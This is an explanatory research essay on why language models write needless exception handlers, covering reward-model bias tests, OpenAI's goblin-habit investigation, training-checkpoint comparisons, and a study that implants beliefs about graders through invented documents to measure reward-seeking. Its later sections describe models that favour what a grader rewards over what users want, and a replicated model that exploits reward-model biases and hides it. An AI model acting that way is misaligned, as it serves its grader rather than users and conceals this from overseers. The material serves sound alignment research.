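Reward models show similar biases outside programming. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of answers to ordinary questions, with the two answers in each pair differing mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or the use of lists. Across five features, the reward models' choices differed from those of most human raters in 39.4% of cases. The researchers also looked for a source of these biases in the human choices used to train the reward models. When only one of two answers had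 a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and the reward models favoured lists even more strongly.

The same check would work for code. An investigator could take the pairs in a preference dataset where only one program has a needless handler and count how often raters chose that program. This would measure how often the reward model's training data favors programs with needless handlers, but the programs in each pair also differ in many other ways, so raters may have chosen for another reason.

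### The paired test

The method that Bharadwaj and colleagues used for lists and jargon can isolate the handler:

1. Collect working functions that do not need a handler, using fault injection to confirm this.
2. Make a twin of each function with a broad handler that returns a default value, and change nothing else.
3. Run the usual tests on both versions and drop any pair with different results.
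4. Have the judge compare the two versions, then compare them again in the opposite order.
5. Count how often the version with the handler wins in both orders, loses in both, or wins in only one.

A short program should insert the handler, because a language model rewriting the function may also improve the names or add a comment. Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, needed a model to rewrite their answers. They had it rewrite each answer a second time to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites, so that both versions had the incidental changes that rewriting introduces.

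The order of the options matters because many judges favour one position. When Mokhova and colleagues swapped the two options in one of their tests, the small model Qwen3-8B never kept its original choice. Mittal and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that Claude Sonnet 4 changed its choice with the order, or gave no valid answer, for about 28% of the code edits. A reward model that scores each program separately has no position bias, so it needs to score each version only once. *Themis* (2026), a family of open reward models for code that can score five separate criteria, would be a good candidate.

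Human raters should do the same comparison without being told what differs. One group should only read the code, a second should also run it, and a third should fix a fault in it a week later. This would show whether the preference weakens once people have to work with the code.

The handler also makes a function longer, so the test needs other twins for comparison:

| Twin of `get_stock` | Change | Purpose |
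|---|---|---|
| Handler | Adds a `try` block that returns 0 on any exception | Measures the preference |
| Length | Adds the same number of lines without a handler | Shows the effect of length |
| Comment | Adds a comment that the lookup is safe | Shows the effect of claimed care |
| Bug | Returns the item's number instead of its quantity | Checks that the judge notices wrong code |

The length twin could look like this:

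```python
def get_stock(db, item_id):
    query = "SELECT quantity FROM stock WHERE id = ?"
    parameter = item_id
    row = db.query_one(query, parameter)
    quantity = row["quantity"]
    return quantity
```

It has six lines, as many as the version with the handler, and behaves exactly like the original. The investigator should also include functions that do need a handler, such as one that reads files for a backup. Comparing the two groups shows whether a judge prefers handlers only where they help, as it should, or equally in both, which would mean it is responding to how they look.

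Suppose a judge compares 400 functions with their twins, and the results are:

| Twin compared with the original | Twin wins in both orders | Depends on order | Original wins in both orders | Twin's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | 180 | 120 | 100 | 60% |
| Length | 140 | 160 | 100 | 55% |

The share counts each order-dependent pair as half a win, so the handler's share is (180 + 60)/400, or 60%. If each pair scores 1, 0.5 or 0, the variance is 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.25 − 0.60², or 0.165, and the standard error is √(0.165/400), or about 0.020. The 95% confidence interval is 56% to 64%. The judge clearly prefers the longer program with the handler to the original.

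The reward model also prefers longer programs without a handler. The two shares differ by 5 points, with a margin of about 5.5 if the two estimates are independent, so the interval runs from −0.5 to 10.5 and length could explain the whole preference. With 1,600 functions and the same shares, the margin would be about 2.7 points, small enough to show that the handler itself has an effect. Comparing the handler twin directly with the length twin would be a simpler test.

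Tests with human raters may need larger samples because raters often have no clear preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found near-ties in 41% of the comparisons from BigCodeArena, where people can run the code, compared with 17.6% in a general chatbot comparison. If several people rate the same pair, or several pairs come from one task, the confidence interval must account for the overlap, because three ratings of one function give less information than single ratings of three functions.

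### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on 29 April 2026, is the best public example to follow for an investigation inside a company, though it concerns a different habit from overusing try/except. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and the article describes how the company found the cause.

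After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, which led OpenAI to check it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the word "goblin" a few times asked for it to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, such as "Nerdy", whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the model had picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

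The prompt explained part of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI therefore used Codex, its coding agent, to examine answers that models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

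That reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if the rate with the prompt had tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without it might have tripled from 0.1% to 0.3%. For rare words, equal ratios also mean nearly equal changes in log-odds. This pattern is consistent with the reward strengthening a single habit shared by both conditions, with the prompt setting the habit's starting rate.

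The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because developers reuse some of the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning as training examples. If those answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to imitate them, even with no reward for doing so. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as habitual words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

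OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI also added an instruction to Codex's prompt that forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other animals unless clearly relevant, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

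The evidence that the reward was a cause is strong because the comparison within tasks agrees with the trend during training, but it doesn't come from an experiment. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the score difference or report retraining a model without the reward. Mentions of goblins dropped when OpenAI retired the personality, but this also removed the prompt that asked for playful language. OpenAI also changed the reward and filtered the data together, so a later drop in mentions would not show how much each had contributed.

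### Applying the same steps to exception handlers

A developer could look for the cause of needless handlers in the same way, starting by counting them separately for each product, system prompt and kind of task. If a coding agent wrote 3% of a company's Python functions but 40% of the needless handlers, the developer would check the rewards specific to that agent first. Handlers may not be so concentrated, since people also write them in all kinds of programs. Needless handlers are also harder to count than mentions of goblins, because finding them takes more than a text search.

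The comparison of rewards within each task needs the most care, because adding a handler can change whether a program passes its tests, while mentioning a goblin normally can't. Suppose a judging model gives 0.8 to programs that work and 0.4 to those that don't, whether or not they have a handler. If 80% of programs with a handler work and 60% of programs without one do, their average scores are 0.72 and 0.64. OpenAI's comparison would then show a higher score for handlers even though they don't affect the judging model's scores. Comparing only working programs removes this difference, but those with handlers may still differ from those without in length or approach. The paired test avoids both problems by scoring two versions of the same program.

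Developers also need to record each reward separately. If the log contains only the total, they can't tell whether a handler raised it by scoring higher on the tests or with the judging model, or by avoiding a penalty for something else. Outsiders can't see these logs, but they can run the paired test on open reward models.

Tracking the habit with and without a suspected reward also works here. If a company rewards "robustness" only in its Java tasks and needless exception handlers also increase in Python, the habit has probably spread beyond the tasks that rewarded it, as long as the Python tasks have no reward that favours handlers, including one from their tests.

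The return of rewarded answers as fine-tuning data may matter even more for code, because developers often keep programs that pass their tests, and a needless handler seldom makes one fail. Suppose 20% of a model's programs contain a needless handler. Developers sample two programs for each task, and a reward model picks one to keep, choosing the version with the handler 55% of the time when only one has it. The share among the programs they keep is

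0.20² + 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 × 0.55 = 21.6%.

If the model learns to match its new examples exactly, and developers repeat this ten times, the rate of needless handlers reaches about 40%. Developers who searched only the last round's examples would find many of these handlers and might conclude that imitation was the cause. They would need to check the earlier rounds to see that the reward model had been selecting examples that contained them.

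## Comparing the same model before and after each stage of training

An investigator can find out when a model began to add needless handlers by giving the same programming tasks to copies saved after each stage of training, called checkpoints, and counting the handlers in the answers. Outsiders can do this only when the developer publishes every checkpoint. The leading companies don't, although researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI have compared checkpoints from the training of o3.

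### Models with public checkpoints

The best-known model family with public checkpoints is OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). For the third generation, Ai2 published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Many other downloadable models have less complete releases. Qwen3 32B, for example, has no public base model.

| Model | Checkpoints after the base model, in order |
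|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |
| Tülu 3 8B (built on Meta's Llama 3.1) | Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, preference tuning, a final alignment stage |
| Instella-MoE | Supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning |

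Instella-MoE is a recent addition. Its developers published the checkpoints and each stage's data mixture, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). Ai2 has newer models too, but the five in *Introducing Olmicro* (30 November 2026) are all base models, so they are useful only for studying how a habit develops during pretraining.

Apertus and RL-Zero are useful because they depart from the usual order of training stages. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows a different behaviour through the OLMo and Apertus checkpoints, describes RL-Zero as reinforcement learning applied to the base model without supervised fine-tuning. If needless exception handlers increase during RL-Zero, the cause cannot be example answers or raters in the later stages. One version of RL-Zero was trained only on code. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed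 that version's checkpoints over 2,400 training steps, but it studied memory, not coding style.

The name of a training stage is a poor guide to what the model learned in it. OLMo 2's training also ends with reinforcement learning, but *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists only passes on mathematics problems for the 13B version. If the model wrote more exception handlers after such a pass, tests on code could not be the direct cause.

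The investigator also has to find the right base model. *Coopshift* (2026) points out that InternLM2 has two possible base models and that the fine-tuned version came from the one without additional pretraining. Using the other would mix the effect of that extra pretraining into the apparent effect of fine-tuning. Developers can also replace the files behind a model's name, so it is best to record the exact version of each checkpoint, as *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) does.

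### Giving every checkpoint the same tasks

A base model asked for a function may write more requests instead. Investigators therefore usually present each task as the start of a Python file, with the function's name, its arguments and a short description, and the model writes the body. They keep only the first function, because a base model often continues writing after the function ends.

Every checkpoint can complete a file like this, but people mostly use the later ones by making requests, so the investigator should test the later checkpoints in both formats. Suppose the base model adds needless handlers to 5% of functions when completing files, and the fine-tuned model adds them to 6% when completing files and 15% when answering requests. The rate for completing files barely changed, so the gap between 5% and 15% is not evidence of a large change in how the model writes code in general.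 Fine-tuning may still have caused the 15% by teaching the model what an answer to a request looks like.

Adding a few solved examples to the prompt would help the base model understand the task, but the model would also copy their style. If none of the examples had an exception handler, the base model's measured rate of handler use would be too low, and the next training stage would appear to cause the difference.

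The temperature should be 1 at every stage, as in the test of imitation, because a lower one would distort the rates. It is also safer to run the checkpoints on one's own machines with identical settings, since Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, found that 47 of 105 models tested through a commercial service did not apply the requested temperature of 0.

Using the same tasks for every checkpoint is not enough if the investigator counts only correct solutions, because later checkpoints solve harder tasks. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and every checkpoint adds needless handlers to 5% of its programs for easy tasks and 25% for hard ones, whether or not the programs work:

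| Checkpoint | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Handler rate in correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Final model | 95% | 65% | 13.1% |

The model's tendency to use try/except hasn't changed, though the rate appears to rise by more than half. Across all programs, the rate is 15% for both checkpoints. But the base model's failed programs include some that are incomplete or don't parse, and counting try/except in those tells us little.

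A good compromise is to report both counts, limiting the count for correct solutions to tasks that every checkpoint solves at least once. Calculating a rate for each task and then averaging the rates keeps a checkpoint's many solutions to easy tasks from dominating. If handlers are much more common in correct solutions than in failed ones on the same task, some may be helping programs pass.

### How the scale changes which stage looks responsible

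Suppose an investigator gives 1,500 tasks that need no handler to four checkpoints, and each writes one function per task:

| Checkpoint | Functions with a handler | Change in percentage points | Log-odds | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2% | | −3.89 | |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 8% | +6 | −2.44 | +1.45 |
| After preference tuning | 20% | +12 | −1.39 | +1.06 |
| After test-based rewards | 35% | +15 | −0.62 | +0.77 |

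In percentage points, test-based rewards had the largest effect and supervised fine-tuning the smallest. In log-odds, the order is exactly reversed.

The percentage points show when the extra handlers appeared in this sequence of training. They are a poor measure of the strength of each stage's effect, because the same change in log-odds adds more points when the rate is closer to 50%. If test-based training had come straight after pretraining and again added 0.77 in log-odds, it would have raised the rate from 2% to only 4.2%. A comparison with RL-Zero could test whether the change in log-odds stays the same without the other stages.

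If the stages' effects are independent, the investigator can also estimate the effect of leaving each one out. The final rate would fall from 35% to 11% without supervised fine-tuning, 16% without preference tuning, and 20% without test-based rewards. Removing supervised fine-tuning would therefore lower the rate the most, even though that stage added the fewest percentage points.

This ranking is uncertain because the base model's 2% rate represents only 30 functions. If the samples are independent, the rise in log-odds from fine-tuning exceeds the rise from test-based rewards by 0.68, with a margin of error of 0.44. It exceeds the rise from preference tuning by 0.39, with a margin of error of 0.54, so the rise from preference tuning could actually be larger.

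### Overused words, before and after tuning

No one seems to have published a count of exception handlers at each stage of training. The closest work on code, *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, compares supervised fine-tuning with DPO (direct preference optimization), a preference-tuning method that needs no separate reward model. Fine-tuning raised the share of secure programs from 70–75% to 84–90%, and DPO afterwards added little. But the researchers were training the models to write better code, so the result doesn't show which stage produces an unwanted habit by accident.

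Studies of overused words are more helpful, because nobody set out to teach models to write "delve". In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had become much more common in scientific abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT used more than people did. They found no sign that the words were unusually common in likely training data, such as Wikipedia and news text.

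They then measured how well two versions of Llama 2 predicted abstracts that people or ChatGPT had written. A lower score means the model found the text less surprising:

| Abstracts | Base version | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| Rewritten by ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than the human ones only for the chat version. This suggests that later training gave the two chatbots a similar style, but the scores cover whole abstracts, not just the 21 words. An experiment with raters in India was inconclusive. The raters showed no clear preference for abstracts with the overused words and tended to reject those with "delve" in the first sentence.

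Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, improved the design. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and compared the words in the continuations. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, which they report as an increase of 8,342%. That percentage is unreliable because 0.6 per million in a sample of 2.3 million words is only one or two uses. A percentage increase in exception handlers would be unreliable for the same reason if the base model almost never wrote them.

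The second half of the study used 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length. In each pair, one abstract had many of the words that tuning had made more common, and the other had few. The researchers recruited 400 people, mostly from African countries, to resemble the workers who rate answers for AI companies. In the 4,039 ratings left after excluding careless participants, raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

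Juzek and Ward report that this small preference is statistically significant, but their test treats every rating as independent. They also ran a regression that accounts for differences between raters and between pairs, and its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the 52.4% preference only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, so it could well be chance. The regression's own significance test doesn't settle this, because it compares the average with 0% instead of 50%.

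The comparison of models also doesn't show which stage of training introduced the words, because the tuned version of Llama had both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Juzek and Ward attribute the change to human preferences partly because nobody had shown that fine-tuning on example answers causes overuse. Later writers have repeated the attribution with even less evidence. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), about the phrase "not X, but Y", calls human feedback "probably the decisive" source of the habit but admits that it has no comparison with a base model.

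### Counts at each separate stage

Two studies from October 2026 fill this gap, and both suggest that supervised fine-tuning matters more than Juzek and Ward assumed. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y" in answers to 1,061 prompts. In all five families of open models they tested, the phrase was more common in the fine-tuned checkpoint than in the base checkpoint. It was more common still after DPO in the two families that had a DPO checkpoint.

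Peng and colleagues also found that the phrase was more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones in the public preference data for those two families. The share of answers containing it was 14.7% higher among preferred answers for Tülu 3 and 26.5% higher for OLMo 2. This fits the rise after DPO, but they say that only controlled retraining could establish the cause.

They judge the phrase much as one would separate needed from needless handlers. Of 307 uses by commercial models, 1.3% were wrong and 52.8% were correct but unnecessary, because the context gave no reason to reject X or X had already been rejected. In a small human sample, 33.3% were unnecessary. The counts at each training stage include every use, so they don't show when the unnecessary ones increased.

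A more serious problem for studying handlers this way is that most of the open models rarely used the phrase. Ten of the 12 checkpoints used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 for people and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial models. If OLMo writes few needless handlers, comparing its checkpoints can't explain why commercial models write many. An investigator should therefore measure the final checkpoint first.

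Parikh studied a simpler habit, the tendency of different models to give the same answer. The test has 96 questions with many valid one-word answers, such as "Name a tree", to which 95% of the answers from 105 models were "oak". This table shows how often each checkpoint gave the most common answer of those 105 models:

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
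|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Fine-tuning produced the largest change in all three models, whether measured in percentage points or log-odds. OLMo 3.1 rose more than Tülu 3 in percentage points (31 against 17), but less in log-odds (1.37 against 1.68).

Part of each step occurred because the base models were bad at answering questions. Parikh therefore compared the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to about six popular answers per question, which doesn't require the model to answer. The base models already ranked the most common answer first for 56–68% of the questions, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1, the figure was 68% both before and after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model put more of its probability on the most common answer.

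The same method would work for exception handlers. The investigator would write a function with and without a needless handler, then compare the probabilities that each checkpoint assigns to the two versions. This avoids the problem of base models generating text unrelated to the task, but it tests only the versions the investigator wrote.

### When later training brings out an old habit

Parikh's result shows why a rise after fine-tuning doesn't prove that fine-tuning created the habit. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that models' answers to open-ended prompts were already very similar after fine-tuning. It suggests that the example answers may have created this similarity, or that fine-tuning may have brought out a similarity that the base model already had.

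The second explanation could account for a rise in handlers. Suppose a base model has learned the rates from the invented corpus described earlier, 2% for library functions and 20% for tutorial functions. Given a bare function header, it mostly writes library code. Fine-tuning then teaches it to answer every request with tutorial code, so its rate rises from about 2% to about 20%, although it has learned nothing new about when people write handlers. To test for this, the investigator can prompt the base model with a programmer's question and the start of a helpful answer. If its rate is already near 20% there, the habit came from pretraining and fine-tuning only made it the default.

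Some habits don't show up in the base model. When Parikh asked OLMo 3.1 to pick any word, the base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, while the fine-tuned model chose it in 27 of 198 (14%). The share then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Testing only the first and last checkpoints is risky because it would have missed most of this rise and fall. The word is rare in the fine-tuning data, appearing 395 times in 2.15 million examples. But some of those examples include a made-up tool that picks random words, and it returned "serendipity" more often than any other word. This match doesn't prove that the examples taught the model the habit.

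Rewards can also make a habit from pretraining dominant. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch, so they knew everything in the pretraining data. It included up to three sets of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code, in different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary language. They then trained the models on school mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

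The models quickly settled on one format and largely dropped the others. One model with 150 million parameters began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. Within one pass through the training problems, it was writing mostly in the TinyGSM format, which gave more correct answers. So a habit present in about a quarter of a model's output can take over even when another is more common at the start.

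But reinforcement learning didn't always favour the most accurate format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data, the model began with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Yet reinforcement learning pushed the model to the OpenMathInstruct1 format, and its accuracy fell. The formula for combining a starting habit with a reward would not have predicted this from the model's initial output. A 1-billion-parameter model favoured ordinary language after the same pretraining that led the smaller one to favour TinyGSM. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved some answers in other formats.

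Zhao and colleagues pretrained a model on TinyGSM alone, then tracked stylistic details that don't affect whether the code gives the right answer. During reinforcement learning, the model increasingly copied the question into a description at the top of the function, left out comments and settled on one style of quotation mark. The code became more uniform even though the reward checked only the answer. A needless exception handler that never runs could spread or disappear in the same way, depending on whether the dominant style included it.

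These were small models trained on mathematics, and nobody has repeated the experiment with handlers. The experiment still suggests a check for models such as OLMo 3, which is to group the base model's programs by overall style and see whether reinforcement learning makes one group more common. If needless handlers, long descriptions and particular variable names increase together, the reward may have favoured the style rather than the handlers themselves.

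### Habits copied from another model

Developers often use other companies' models to write training examples, which can make it hard to tell where a habit began. Even the "pretraining" data in *Echo Chamber* included solutions by GPT-3.5 and the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, both of which had been trained further after pretraining. A habit the small models learned from those solutions could therefore have started with the rewards used to train GPT-3.5.

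Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on functions from two sources. Another company's model wrote 60% of them, and 25% of those have needless handlers. People wrote the other 40%, and 5% of those do. Overall, 17% of the functions have needless handlers. If the base model's rate was 5% and the fine-tuned model matches its examples, comparing checkpoints correctly shows a rise from 5% to 17% at fine-tuning. But the other model's 25% rate comes from its own training, which could have involved raters, tests or examples from yet another model.

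*OLMo-Detect* names the public datasets used in OLMo 2's fine-tuning and preference tuning, so the investigator can look at the training examples. The investigator should count needless try/except blocks separately for each source and, where the dataset records which model wrote each answer, for each model. If the rate in the fine-tuned model's output is close to the average in its training examples, imitation is enough to explain why the rate rose during fine-tuning.

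Preference tuning can pass on habits in the same way. In OLMo 3, this stage relies on "delta learning", in which the preferred answer comes from a stronger model and the rejected answer from a weaker one. If the stronger model writes more exception handlers, DPO will train OLMo to write more of them too. A rise in handlers at this stage would therefore be evidence about the difference between those two models, not about human preferences.

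### Longer programs and mid-training

Later checkpoints often write longer programs, which have more places for a handler. If every line has a 2% chance of starting one, 15% of eight-line functions will contain a handler, compared with 33% of 20-line functions. The log-odds rise by about 1 even though the rate per line stays the same.

*Show and Tell* (2025) found that length and defensive code tend to change together. With no system prompt, a model's programs averaged 2,560 tokens. A short set of coding principles cut this to 1,113, and defensive code became less common too. When the researchers then asked for a revision with better "readability, maintainability, and error handling", length and defensive code both increased.

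Peng and colleagues separate these effects for their phrase with a formula that also works for handlers:

handlers per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × *A* × *B* / *L*,

where *A* is the share of functions with at least one handler, *B* is the average number of handlers in those functions, and *L* is the average length of all functions in lines. Suppose *A* is 10%, *B* is 1.2 and *L* is 10 before some stage, and 20%, 1.5 and 25 after it. The result is 12 handlers per 1,000 lines both times, although twice as many functions now contain one. Whether this counts as a stronger habit depends on what the extra lines do. If they read files and call other services, more handlers may be reasonable. If they are comments, the number of handlers per operation has risen and the rate per line conceals it.

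Comparing only functions of equal length can overcorrect, because a `try` block itself adds lines. Measuring length after removing the handlers is better.

The boundary between pretraining and later stages is also less clear than it looks in the table of checkpoints. Many developers end pretraining with mid-training, a shorter period of training on carefully chosen data that can include questions with answers and exercises written by models. The published base model has usually been through mid-training, so it may already have learned from examples typical of fine-tuning.

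*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses OLMo 3 checkpoints from three successive stages before fine-tuning. The first stage runs for 1,413,814 steps and the second, mid-training, for 47,600. Suppose a model adds needless handlers to 4% of functions at the end of the first stage, 11% after mid-training and 13% after supervised fine-tuning. The largest rise, 1.09 in log-odds, comes during mid-training, so the next step would be to search the mid-training data for model-written exercises. Without the earlier checkpoint, an investigator would see only the published base model's 11% and conclude that most of the habit came from code on the internet.

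## Changing what a model believes its grader wants

Besides imitation and direct reinforcement, a model may add exception handlers because it expects its grader to reward them. Suppose a model has learned from many code-review checklists that good code handles errors. It then goes through reinforcement learning, where working out what the grader wants earns higher scores on all kinds of tasks. It might start adding handlers to please the grader, even if no grader ever gave a program a higher score for having one. This is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

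Most tests probably give the same reward to code with and without the extra try/except. This counts against direct reinforcement but not against reward-seeking, because a model can act on a wrong guess about the grader as long as the guess doesn't lower its reward.

The two routes also differ in how the model should respond to new information. If rewards have simply made handlers more likely, the model may have no concept of a grader, so changing its beliefs about graders should have little effect on its code. A reward-seeking model should change its code as soon as its beliefs about the grader change, without any new rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this difference to measure reward-seeking. It studies three choices of coding style: try/except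 or fail-fast code, single or double quotation marks, and for-loops or list comprehensions (a one-line way to build a list).

### Why they did not just tell the model

The easiest experiment is to state in the prompt that the grader prefers try/except and users prefer fail-fast code, then swap the two preferences and compare the results. But a capable model may not believe the statement, especially if it is as odd as a claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on for-loops. The model may also recognise the conflict as a test and choose whatever it thinks the testers want. In one case, GPT-5.5 raised the possibility that a stated grader preference was a trap.

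Højmark and colleagues tried the prompt method anyway, on an early and a late checkpoint from the training of OpenAI's o3. Both checkpoints' choices shifted towards the grader's stated preference, but which checkpoint shifted more depended on where the statement appeared. When it was in the user's message, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed the early checkpoint's choices by 56 percentage points and the late one's by 69. When it was in the system or developer message, the early checkpoint's choices changed more.

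GPT-5.5 was even less stable. With the preferences in the user's message, it moved towards the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in another. When the researchers added a short tag mentioning a "subtle bug", it moved slightly away from the grader in both. The models also often ignored the preferences unless the prompt told them to think about the preferences.

The prompt method doesn't clearly show whether reward-seeking grew during training, while the method the researchers used instead shows a rise. They trust the second result partly because they expected a rise, but that expectation is not independent evidence. A better reason is that the prompt results were unstable. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken its response to any preference stated in a prompt.

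### Teaching a belief with invented documents

The other method is to fine-tune the model on invented documents that present the belief as fact. "Belief" here means information that the model can repeat when asked and may act on.

The researchers described a fictional world in a few paragraphs, for example one in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with try/except. A language model split the description into facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers. The researchers then trained the model under study to predict the next token of these documents, as in pretraining. The coding tasks that followed mentioned no one's preferences, so the prompt contained no conflict for the model to recognise as a test.

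The documents could describe the preferences of four parties: the grader, people who use coding models, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law served as a control, since an invented regulation about coding style should have little influence on a model. Combining the four parties with three style choices and two possible preferences for each choice gave 24 fictional worlds. Each world had the same number of documents and almost exactly the same number of tokens, about 10 million.

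The researchers tried to limit the documents to describing what each party prefers, without showing AI models acting on those preferences, because a model could simply imitate that behaviour. But the documents do contain code. For example, a fictional company's style guide describes what users want and is full of try/except blocks.

The guide also shows what counts as defensive code in the experiment. It discourages `except Exception: return None` and recommends handlers that name a specific exception. Yet one of its recommended functions checks that a score is between 0 and 1, raises an exception if it isn't, then catches it, logs a warning and returns "unknown". This function still swallows the exception, but with a narrow handler. The style therefore overlaps with the habit programmers complain about, though Pylint's rule against broad handlers would miss much of it. The fail-fast alternative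 uses `assert`, which stops the program if a condition is false, or raises an exception without catching it.

Marks and colleagues had earlier trained a model on invented documents about what reward models score highly, and the model then behaved accordingly. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a replication of that model, which exploits the biases of reward models and hides this.

### Why the model needs two opposed beliefs

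If a model learns only that the grader rewards try/except and then writes more of it, the model may be trying to get a higher score. It may also have inferred that users want try/except.

In early experiments, the researchers gave a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership documents saying that EU law required list comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. Models changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents named, so the researchers could not tell from the change whom a model was trying to please.

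The solution was to teach each model two opposite preferences, then train a second copy with the preferences swapped. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's post about the experiment, define the grader gap as a difference between the two copies. For try/except, with users as the other party, it is

gap = rate(grader wants try/except, users want fail-fast) − rate(grader wants fail-fast, users want try/except),

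where each rate is the share of programs that use try/except. The invented figures below show how different models would score:

| What the model does | Grader wants try/except, users want fail-fast | Grader wants fail-fast, users want try/except | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the grader | 50% | 20% | +30 points |
| Follows users | 20% | 50% | −30 points |
| Ignores both | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Imitates the code in the documents | 45% | 45% | 0 |

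As the last row shows, the code in the documents is less of a problem than it seems, because both copies train on about the same amount of try/except code. Imitating it raises both rates and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Højmark and colleagues report most of their results in log-odds. The log-odds of 50% and 20% are 0 and −1.39, so the gap in the first row is 1.39. The odds of try/except are therefore four times as high in the first copy. They add one to each count, instead of the usual one half, to allow for rates of 0.

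### A check on models with a known preference

To test whether the gap identifies the right party, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One was trained to please the grader, one to please users, and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make each version, they put the original model in a workspace whose files contained conflicting preferences, told it to follow one party, and kept the runs in which it did. They then removed any mention of the instruction from the model's reasoning in those runs and fine-tuned the model on the edited runs.

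The check worked well on Short Python Tasks, a set of 100 requests for small functions. For each of the three style choices, including try/except, every model's largest gap favoured the party it had learned to please. With list comprehensions, for example, the gap for the model trained to please the grader was 81 points in favour of the grader over users.

One answer shows how a belief can produce needless handlers. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership was also trained on documents in which the leadership wants try/except. When asked to write a function that replaces "bad" with "good" in a list of sentences, it planned separate try/except blocks for checking the input, processing the sentences and making the replacement, and reasoned that the company's board expected this precision. Because this model was trained to please the leadership, the example doesn't show how an ordinary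 model would react.

The results were weaker on three other coding evaluations. The model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on the average of the three style choices, though on try/except alone it favoured users in two of the three evaluations. The original gpt-oss-120b had also leaned towards the grader, and the training moved the average gap towards users in all four evaluations. The gap therefore seems to be a better measure of how training changed a model than of which party the model favours overall.

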